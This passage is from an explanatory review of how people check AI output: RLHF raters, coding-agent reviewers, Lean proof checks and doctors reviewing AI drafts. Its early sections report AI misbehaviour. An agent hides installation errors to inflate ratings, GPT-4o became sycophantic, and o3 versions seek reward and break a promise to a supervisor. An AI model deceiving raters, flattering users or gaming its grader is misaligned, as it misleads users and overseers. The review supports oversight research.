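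The human results still show that people with little time accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But these results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such models, at least for the story questions. The evidence is less clear for programming, because the same software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming models, but would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on programming.

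### Raters who see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the evidence but not the time to use it, whereas a rater who judges an AI agent by its final report or log may not have the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its analysis, a rater sees part of what happened, guesses the rest, and scores the agent on that guess. The score therefore equals the true value of what the agent did, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate.

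Training on these ratings can produce two failures, both defined by comparison with the best possible agent. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the trained agent more on average than they would the best agent, so the trained agent scores higher. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the trained agent less, but it does less valuable work because it spends effort on making a good impression.

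For an example of deceptive inflation, suppose an assistant has to install some software, and the attempt fails half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −3, since the user doesn't learn of it. Never trying is worth 0. On average, trying openly is worth 2 points and trying with errors hidden is worth 1.5. The rater sees only the log. When it contains no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so she gives −0.3 points. Under her ratings, hiding errors earns an average of 2.85 points and trying openly earns 2, so training favours hiding. Training would favour trying openly only if she thought a log with no message had more than a two-in-three chance of being a hidden failure.

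Suspicion can cause overjustification instead. Some installers print nothing when they succeed. A rater who takes this silence to mean that the assistant skipped the installation will reward an assistant that prints a long log, even though she would rather not read it and the installation was done either way. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

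Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such ratings leads away from the best behaviour, at least one of the two failures must occur. The trained agent scores higher than the best agent but does less valuable work, so raters must overestimate its work more, or underestimate it less, than they would the best agent's. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that raters choose between outcomes in a standard, mildly random way, and that they make unlimited comparisons. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect no improvement from this.

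A training method could in principle correct for what raters can't see. In four toy experiments with simulated raters, a method with exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs found the best behaviour three times, once by luck, while ordinary RLHF never did. Nobody has such knowledge of real raters, and in some cases even that knowledge would not be enough, because the ratings fit several accounts of what the rater wants. In this example, it would be more practical to show raters the installer's exit status, which records whether it succeeded.

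### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this kind of problem reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

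The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In the rating formula, the new signal lowered w. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data was probably one cause among several.

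Nobody asked users who clicked thumbs-up whether the answer was true or good for them, so they weren't necessarily substituting a proxy for either question. The substitution came later, when their liking an answer was treated as a measure of its quality. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they distinguish this from training on the judgements of hired raters, who have instructions about what to judge.

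OpenAI's review before launch relied partly on users' approval, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that came from training on that same approval. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, whose clicks and preferences were favourable, and its automated tests also looked good. None of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

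OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This measure may catch flattery that people tire of, but someone can remain satisfied with a false answer for years. Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction. They subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

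### Models that side with their grader

When answers with a certain feature score well, training makes them more common, even if the model doesn't represent its raters at all. But a model may also learn to work out what will score well and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

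Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how an AI system had responded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

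In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change was the drop to 9%. Another test, which involved falsifying records, showed a similar pattern.

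The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, leadership or an invented EU law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little or no trend, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. Still, the evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

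The result is only indirect evidence about human raters, because the grader in the documents was an automated system that scores code, and no person rated anything in the experiment. Programming tasks often make it obvious what a grader will check, such as whether the tests pass, whereas human ratings come from many people who disagree. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and note that a chat model trained on human feedback might be most attentive to rewards in conversation. Some evidence closer to that case comes from Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which describes a model that learned to exploit the biases of reward models and kept doing so in situations outside its training. But researchers deliberately trained the model to do this, so the work shows that the behaviour is possible, not that ordinary ratings produce it.

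If ordinary ratings did produce a reward-seeking model, changing what raters check would affect it differently from a model that had only picked up a confident style. The confident model would keep its style until further training removed it. The reward-seeking model might adapt as soon as it had information about the new checks, and become more accurate where it predicted raters would check, but not elsewhere.

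Training can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover. This is an encouraging sign of what a better reward can do, but a reward-seeking model could also do well on such tests if it recognised what they measured. The tests would therefore need to include situations in which the model has no reason to expect a grader.

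## Code and proofs: when a passed test stands in for correctness

Reviewers of programs and mathematical proofs can leave part of the checking to a computer. Tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A mathematician can translate a proof into a formal language and have software check every step. But tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, and the software checks only the formal statement somebody wrote. A reviewer who takes a pass to mean that the program does its job, or that the original argument is sound, has relied on a proxy for the real claim.

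### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues followed up their interviews with an experiment. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short tasks in which an AI agent wrote a function for them. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that no visible warning or failed test reveals. In the other two, the code failed the tests and a comment pointed to the problem.

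Participants could hand in their code only after it passed these tests, which they couldn't see. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, so they had the means to find the silent defects. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

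| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests. In 40, they checked a risk specific to the task. These specific checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, and participants recognised it in 30. They fixed 26 of these 30 defects, plus one after a generic check and one by reading and editing the code. More than half of the misses were in tasks where participants did extra checks but aimed none at a particular risk, and few were in tasks with no extra checks.

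One task shows why such checks fail. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. With some made-up amounts, the correct and defective versions compare as follows:

| Input | Correct total | Defective total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
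| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Rerunning an example without a refund is a surface check with a likelihood ratio of 1, because the correct and defective versions return the same total however often the programmer runs it. Testing a cancelled charge is more careful and checks a real requirement, but it can't expose this defect either. To find it, the programmer has to test an example that includes a refund and know what the total should be.

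Nine of the 12 people who had this defect fixed it, the highest rate for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged two classes when one began at the minute the other ended. Because the rates ranged from 8% to 75%, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It isn't an estimate of the share of defects programmers catch at work, where they may also have more to lose. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to need as much effort.

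### Confidence, time and practice

Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in their work. After each task, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements from 1 to 5, and they gave a 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three). Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore give a manager little help in deciding which approvals to recheck.

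Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. These ratings were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably spend more time or run more code than others.

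Participants took 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

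After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, in just over 90% of tasks, but aimed more of them at a specific requirement. They also got better at interpreting the results of their checks: when they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. One participant said the feedback had suggested there might be a trap in the questions. Feedback may therefore have helped, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain the improvement. Each person also met the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, which some may have noticed.

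A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues still found this difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive, and the second figure comes from just six people. If it holds more widely, users of a mostly reliable agent will seldom be this alert when they encounter a silent defect.

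### How developers check agents' code at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, most of them daily. They identified four shortcuts developers take when reviewing finished code. Developers treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, and passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. They skim the code and the agent's summaries for signs of trouble, and they tend to trust the agent when it uses a language or library they don't know. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so some of these habits may reflect that company's culture.

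Reviewing a plan is a weak proxy for checking the code for defects like the one in the refund task, since a plan can correctly include subtracting refunds while the code ignores them. Relying on tests is easier to defend. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, and the cases captured everything the product's designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. That may be true, but somebody would then have to notice that no test includes a refund. Test suites can leave out a good deal. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites a standard benchmark on which a substantial share of the solutions accepted as correct failed under more thorough tests.

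Not every developer took these shortcuts, and some took them only where errors would do little harm. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of code, not as laziness. Correcting an agent adds to that volume, because the agent may change other parts of the program while fixing one, and the developer then has to review everything again. This repeated review probably adds to the fatigue of constant checking.

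Scientists who write their own programs rarely mention tests. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' written accounts of one occasion when they used AI for programming. About 53% described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running code reveals crashes and strange results, but researchers often write a program because they don't yet know the answer, so a plausible wrong number may not look strange to them. Their confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably linked to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. Some researchers may have left checks out of a short written answer, but probably not so many that automated tests were actually common.

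When an AI model also writes the checks, the reviewer has to evaluate those too. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgement was a choice between right and wrong, they accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, so they were only about 1.5 times as likely to approve a correct assertion as an incorrect one. Adding explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

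### What reviewers say they demand

In many software projects, a developer proposes a change as a *pull request*, which someone else reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written by AI.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
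|---|---|---|
| Have high or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve and note the doubt if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

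61% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, but they reported using about as many kinds of check for AI-written code (2.9 on average) as for human-written code (3.0). They were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code (65% compared with 52%), but less likely to treat tests as sufficient grounds for approval. The last two answers are consistent, because a failed test can be far more informative than a pass.

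If the reviewers do what they described, their approach is roughly right, since working through the critical cases would lead a programmer to test a refund. But nobody observed them at work, and asking about human and AI code side by side may have encouraged them to describe a contrast. The survey also can't show whether their checks were relevant. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, someone who had only rerun the supplied example could truthfully have reported going beyond the required tests.

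The two groups are also hard to compare. More than half of the survey's respondents had over seven years of experience in software development, and they described real projects. The experiment's participants were mostly intermediate programmers doing invented tasks. Experienced reviewers may well catch more, but the survey doesn't measure how much more.

Experiments on whether people treat AI-written code differently have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code that carried a human or an AI label. The label had no detectable effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. In a laboratory study with 28 students, those who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking.

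A label may matter less than other information reviewers have in real projects. In the survey, 29% said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. Several explained that they could usually ask a human author why the code worked as it did. The person who submits AI-written code may be unable to answer. In an experiment with isolated revisions, reviewers usually have nobody to ask about either kind of code, so this difference disappears.

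### What a proof checker settles

Tests check a program on only some inputs, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in its formal language, but a person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

Eigner and colleagues separate three things in any check. The *claim* is what the author states in words or formulas. The *artefact* is what the computer checks, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The *verdict* is the result, for example "proof accepted". If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, so the verdict is reliable for the artefact. But Lean can't establish that the artefact expresses the claim.

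They illustrate the difference with the claim that the largest value of f(x) = x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The derivative is (1 − x)·e^(−x), which is zero at x = 1, so the largest value is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if 0.37 is an exact value and true if it is rounded to two decimal places. An AI agent wrote both readings as formal statements, and Lean disproved the exact one and proved the rounded one, but only the claim's author knows which one he meant.

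An artefact is *statement-faithful* to a claim if it establishes the same result, with the same assumptions, objects and quantities. It is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but checking whether the written proof is sound requires argument-faithfulness too.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that Lean can accept an AI's translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although the original expression equals 1 there. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither is negative in this range.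 ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. The theorem was true, but Lean's acceptance of the new proof was no evidence that the original proof was valid.

When an AI system keeps revising its Lean translation of a written proof until Lean accepts it, nothing requires it to preserve a faulty step, and it may replace sound steps too. Lean's acceptance is strong evidence that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right. But it may be only a surface check on the written argument, since a capable system can find a valid proof of a true theorem whether or not the original was sound.

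### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same issue affects a much more important result, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean version proves the theorem, but they found that parts of the Lean version don't match the written proof.

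One mismatch concerns a lemma about an operator N, which differentiates a function in a fixed direction. The written version bounds the result of undoing that operation:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.

Here F is the given function, Cₘ is a constant, and ‖·‖ᵣ is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The written lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the result. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it assumes more and establishes a weaker bound.

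The difference comes from the two proofs. The written one breaks F into waves with frequencies k. Undoing N can multiply the size of a wave by about 1 + |k|, while the four spare derivatives of F contribute a factor of (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. The product is about (1 + |k|)⁻³, which has a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof uses a sum with an exponent of −4, which requires one more derivative. The weaker bound was enough for the final theorem, but the stronger one in the written lemma has not been machine-checked.

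The written and Lean proofs also differ in an estimate used to show that two solutions are the same. The written estimate depends on a local measure of the difference between their velocities. The Lean version also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and its bound is proved by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they don't claim that either written estimate is wrong.

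ChatGPT identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes when the researchers asked about that part of the proof. AI systems can therefore help find unfaithful translations, although the researchers had already chosen where to look. They describe checking such examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A theorem is still true if a system changes the argument for it, but if the system changes the statement, the proof may not support the original claim at all. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a system that should formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" in place of "odd". Lean would accept a correct proof of the second statement, and its verdict would not reveal the substitution.

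A less obvious error can come from Lean's default values. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets r to 1, and Lean accepts the identity. The formal statement is true, but it hides the error in the textbook's definition.

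Such errors have also occurred on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, members of the Lean community soon found serious errors. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader who examined those formalisations concluded that none was accurate. The project had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations kept their meaning. The criticisms come from an online discussion of particular books, so they don't provide an error rate for all 26.

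Eigner and colleagues argue that agreement between AI systems is never evidence that a translation is faithful, because two systems can misread a claim in the same way. "Never" seems too strong, since systems that misread for different reasons would sometimes disagree. But models trained on similar text may share many misreadings. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted their reports more when they were similar. The usefulness of this check also depends on how often both agents make the same mistake.

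A more direct test is to change one assumption or input and run the check again. If the result should change but doesn't, the artefact isn't using that assumption or input. In the refund task, removing the refund from the last example should raise the total from $0 to $50, but the defective program returns $50 both times. Eigner and colleagues also recommend translating each artefact literally back into ordinary language and comparing it with the claim. This can expose a swapped word such as "prime", but the translation can introduce new errors.

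### The limits of automatic checking

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can detect every failed definition of this kind. Like the textbook example, the definitions they consider take n to be the smallest natural number for which a polynomial equation in n and at least nine other variables has no solution. A faithful translator would have to determine whether such an n exists and decline to translate the passage if it doesn't.

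Deciding whether the equation has a solution for a single value of n can be as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve that problem in every case. If a translator had a device that could, the translator could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find a suitable n if one existed, but would otherwise search forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this difficulty in every case. They then construct definitions that remain undecidable even with more powerful devices of the same kind, at every level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty.

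The theorem applies to a translator that must give a correct answer for every possible text. It doesn't imply that ordinary theorems are hard to translate, and a system that answered "undecided" in difficult cases would not contradict it. It also doesn't show that people do better. Eigner and colleagues take it as a reason to leave such decisions to a human, but an author may have no idea whether the number he defined exists. Their 0.37 example is a better argument for involving the author, because the missing information in that case is what the author meant.

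How much people still have to check depends on which question they need to answer. Bastounis and colleagues worry that longer proofs will make mistranslations harder to catch, and cite Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. That length is a serious obstacle to comparing the formal argument with a written one. But the theorem is only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, so a person can check the formal statement without reading the proof. Results that rely on many specialised definitions take longer to check, because an error in any definition can change what the theorem means.

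The number of results is also growing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, and Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of their main results had Lean versions. To see what has been proved in those cases, reviewers can concentrate on the formal statements and definitions, though they need to understand both Lean and the mathematics. They have to check the written proofs of the remaining results.

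## Doctors and insurers reviewing machine output

A programmer can run a test on AI-written code, but a doctor reviewing an AI's draft usually has to compare it with a patient's message, a scan or her own memory of a visit. If she approves a wrong draft, she may have checked something easier than whether it was correct, deferred to the AI or not checked it at all. Medical studies show how often doctors approve wrong outputs more clearly than they show why.

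### Replies to patients' messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' online portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies, as summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area edited and "sent" AI-drafted replies to 18 fictitious messages.

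Four drafts contained a significant error. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each of the four errors. Only five caught the ketoacidosis. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft without editing it. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four.

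These ranges imply that at least four doctors edited each faulty draft and still sent the error. Some may have tried to fix the problem without fully succeeding, while others presumably changed only the wording.

In the ketoacidosis case, the doctor had to judge what was wrong with the child. It was easier to judge whether the draft gave kind and sensible advice about a stomach virus, which it may well have done. The doctors' opinions afterwards are consistent with their having judged the easier question, since 75% agreed that the drafts were empathetic and 70% that they were accurate. But they were rating the drafts as a whole, and 14 of the 18 had no significant error, so a favourable opinion was reasonable.

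The study therefore shows that doctors accepted faulty drafts, but not that they did so because they checked an easy proxy instead of the real claim. To test for that, researchers could ask doctors who had just approved the draft what might be causing the child's symptoms. Doctors may also have missed the four errors for different reasons. Anyone who reads closely can spot a misspelt drug name, but only a doctor who knows the current vaccination guidance can tell that a draft is out of date. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made doctors less vigilant. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the same signs when writing their own replies.

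Doctors sometimes do address the real question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 portal conversations. In one, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft said the drug might require some adjustment in diet. Her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Such corrections take time, and one of the researchers thinks rewriting three quarters of a draft may take longer than starting from scratch. A busy doctor therefore has a reason to let a passable draft stand.

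### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The evidence for deference is stronger in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

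| Radiologists' experience | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. But wrong suggestions may not account for all of it, because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't measure how well radiologists did without the system. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended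 on the ratings.

Doctors may defer to advice in general, not just to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, included the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten readers from the British health service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms first without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full results from July 2026, gives figures for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the system failed to mark. The readers'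 median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

The readers looked at these images only slightly less when they had AI, fixing their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. That seems too small a change to explain so many extra misses. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the system hadn't marked it, although these averages don't show where they looked. Treating an unmarked area as probably normal is reasonable when a system rarely misses a cancer, but this one missed 14 of the 40 in the test.

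False marks did less harm. In cases that had them, readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal findings with AI, compared with 21% without it. A reader can check a mark by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole image to check that nothing is missing. The system also displayed a suspicion score out of 100 beside each mark. On one normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Readers may have deferred to the low scores, which were right in this case.

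AI support can improve screening overall even if readers defer to it when it is wrong. Sánchez cites a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of false alarms. Long-term use may still weaken the skills reviewers need. Sánchez also describes a study of 19 experienced Polish endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Because the study simply compared these two periods, other changes may explain some of the fall.

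### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis, so a doctor could check them before accepting the diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

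Doctors who received only sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the difference on the three with faulty advice was about 28 points.

This looks like deference, though some doctors may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors. The trial also doesn't show that doctors did worse than they would have done alone, because the comparison group had good advice, which may have raised its scores. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

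Doctors also pass over good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on complex cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would probably have scored much higher if they had deferred to it.

The form of the advice may affect how readily doctors accept it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with or without diagnoses from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points. The other formats brought no clear improvement. When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis at these rates:

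| What the radiologists saw | Explanation was correct | Explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

If radiologists had been checking the explanations, they should have accepted fewer diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation, but there is no sign that they did. However, GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in only five, seven and four of the 20 cases for the three formats, so each percentage is based on few cases, and not always the same ones. A radiologist could also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help, so agreeing with a wrong output does not prove deference.

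### Influence that agreement rates miss

AI advice can also change a doctor's decision without the doctor agreeing with it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 American critical care doctors. The doctors had to decide how much fluid to give for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each doctor treated four to six complicated cases on paper, with AI advice on all but one. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the advice.

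| AI advice | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made doctors' decisions significantly better or worse than no advice. But doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had always followed it, and significantly better than doctors who were told which treatments to avoid.

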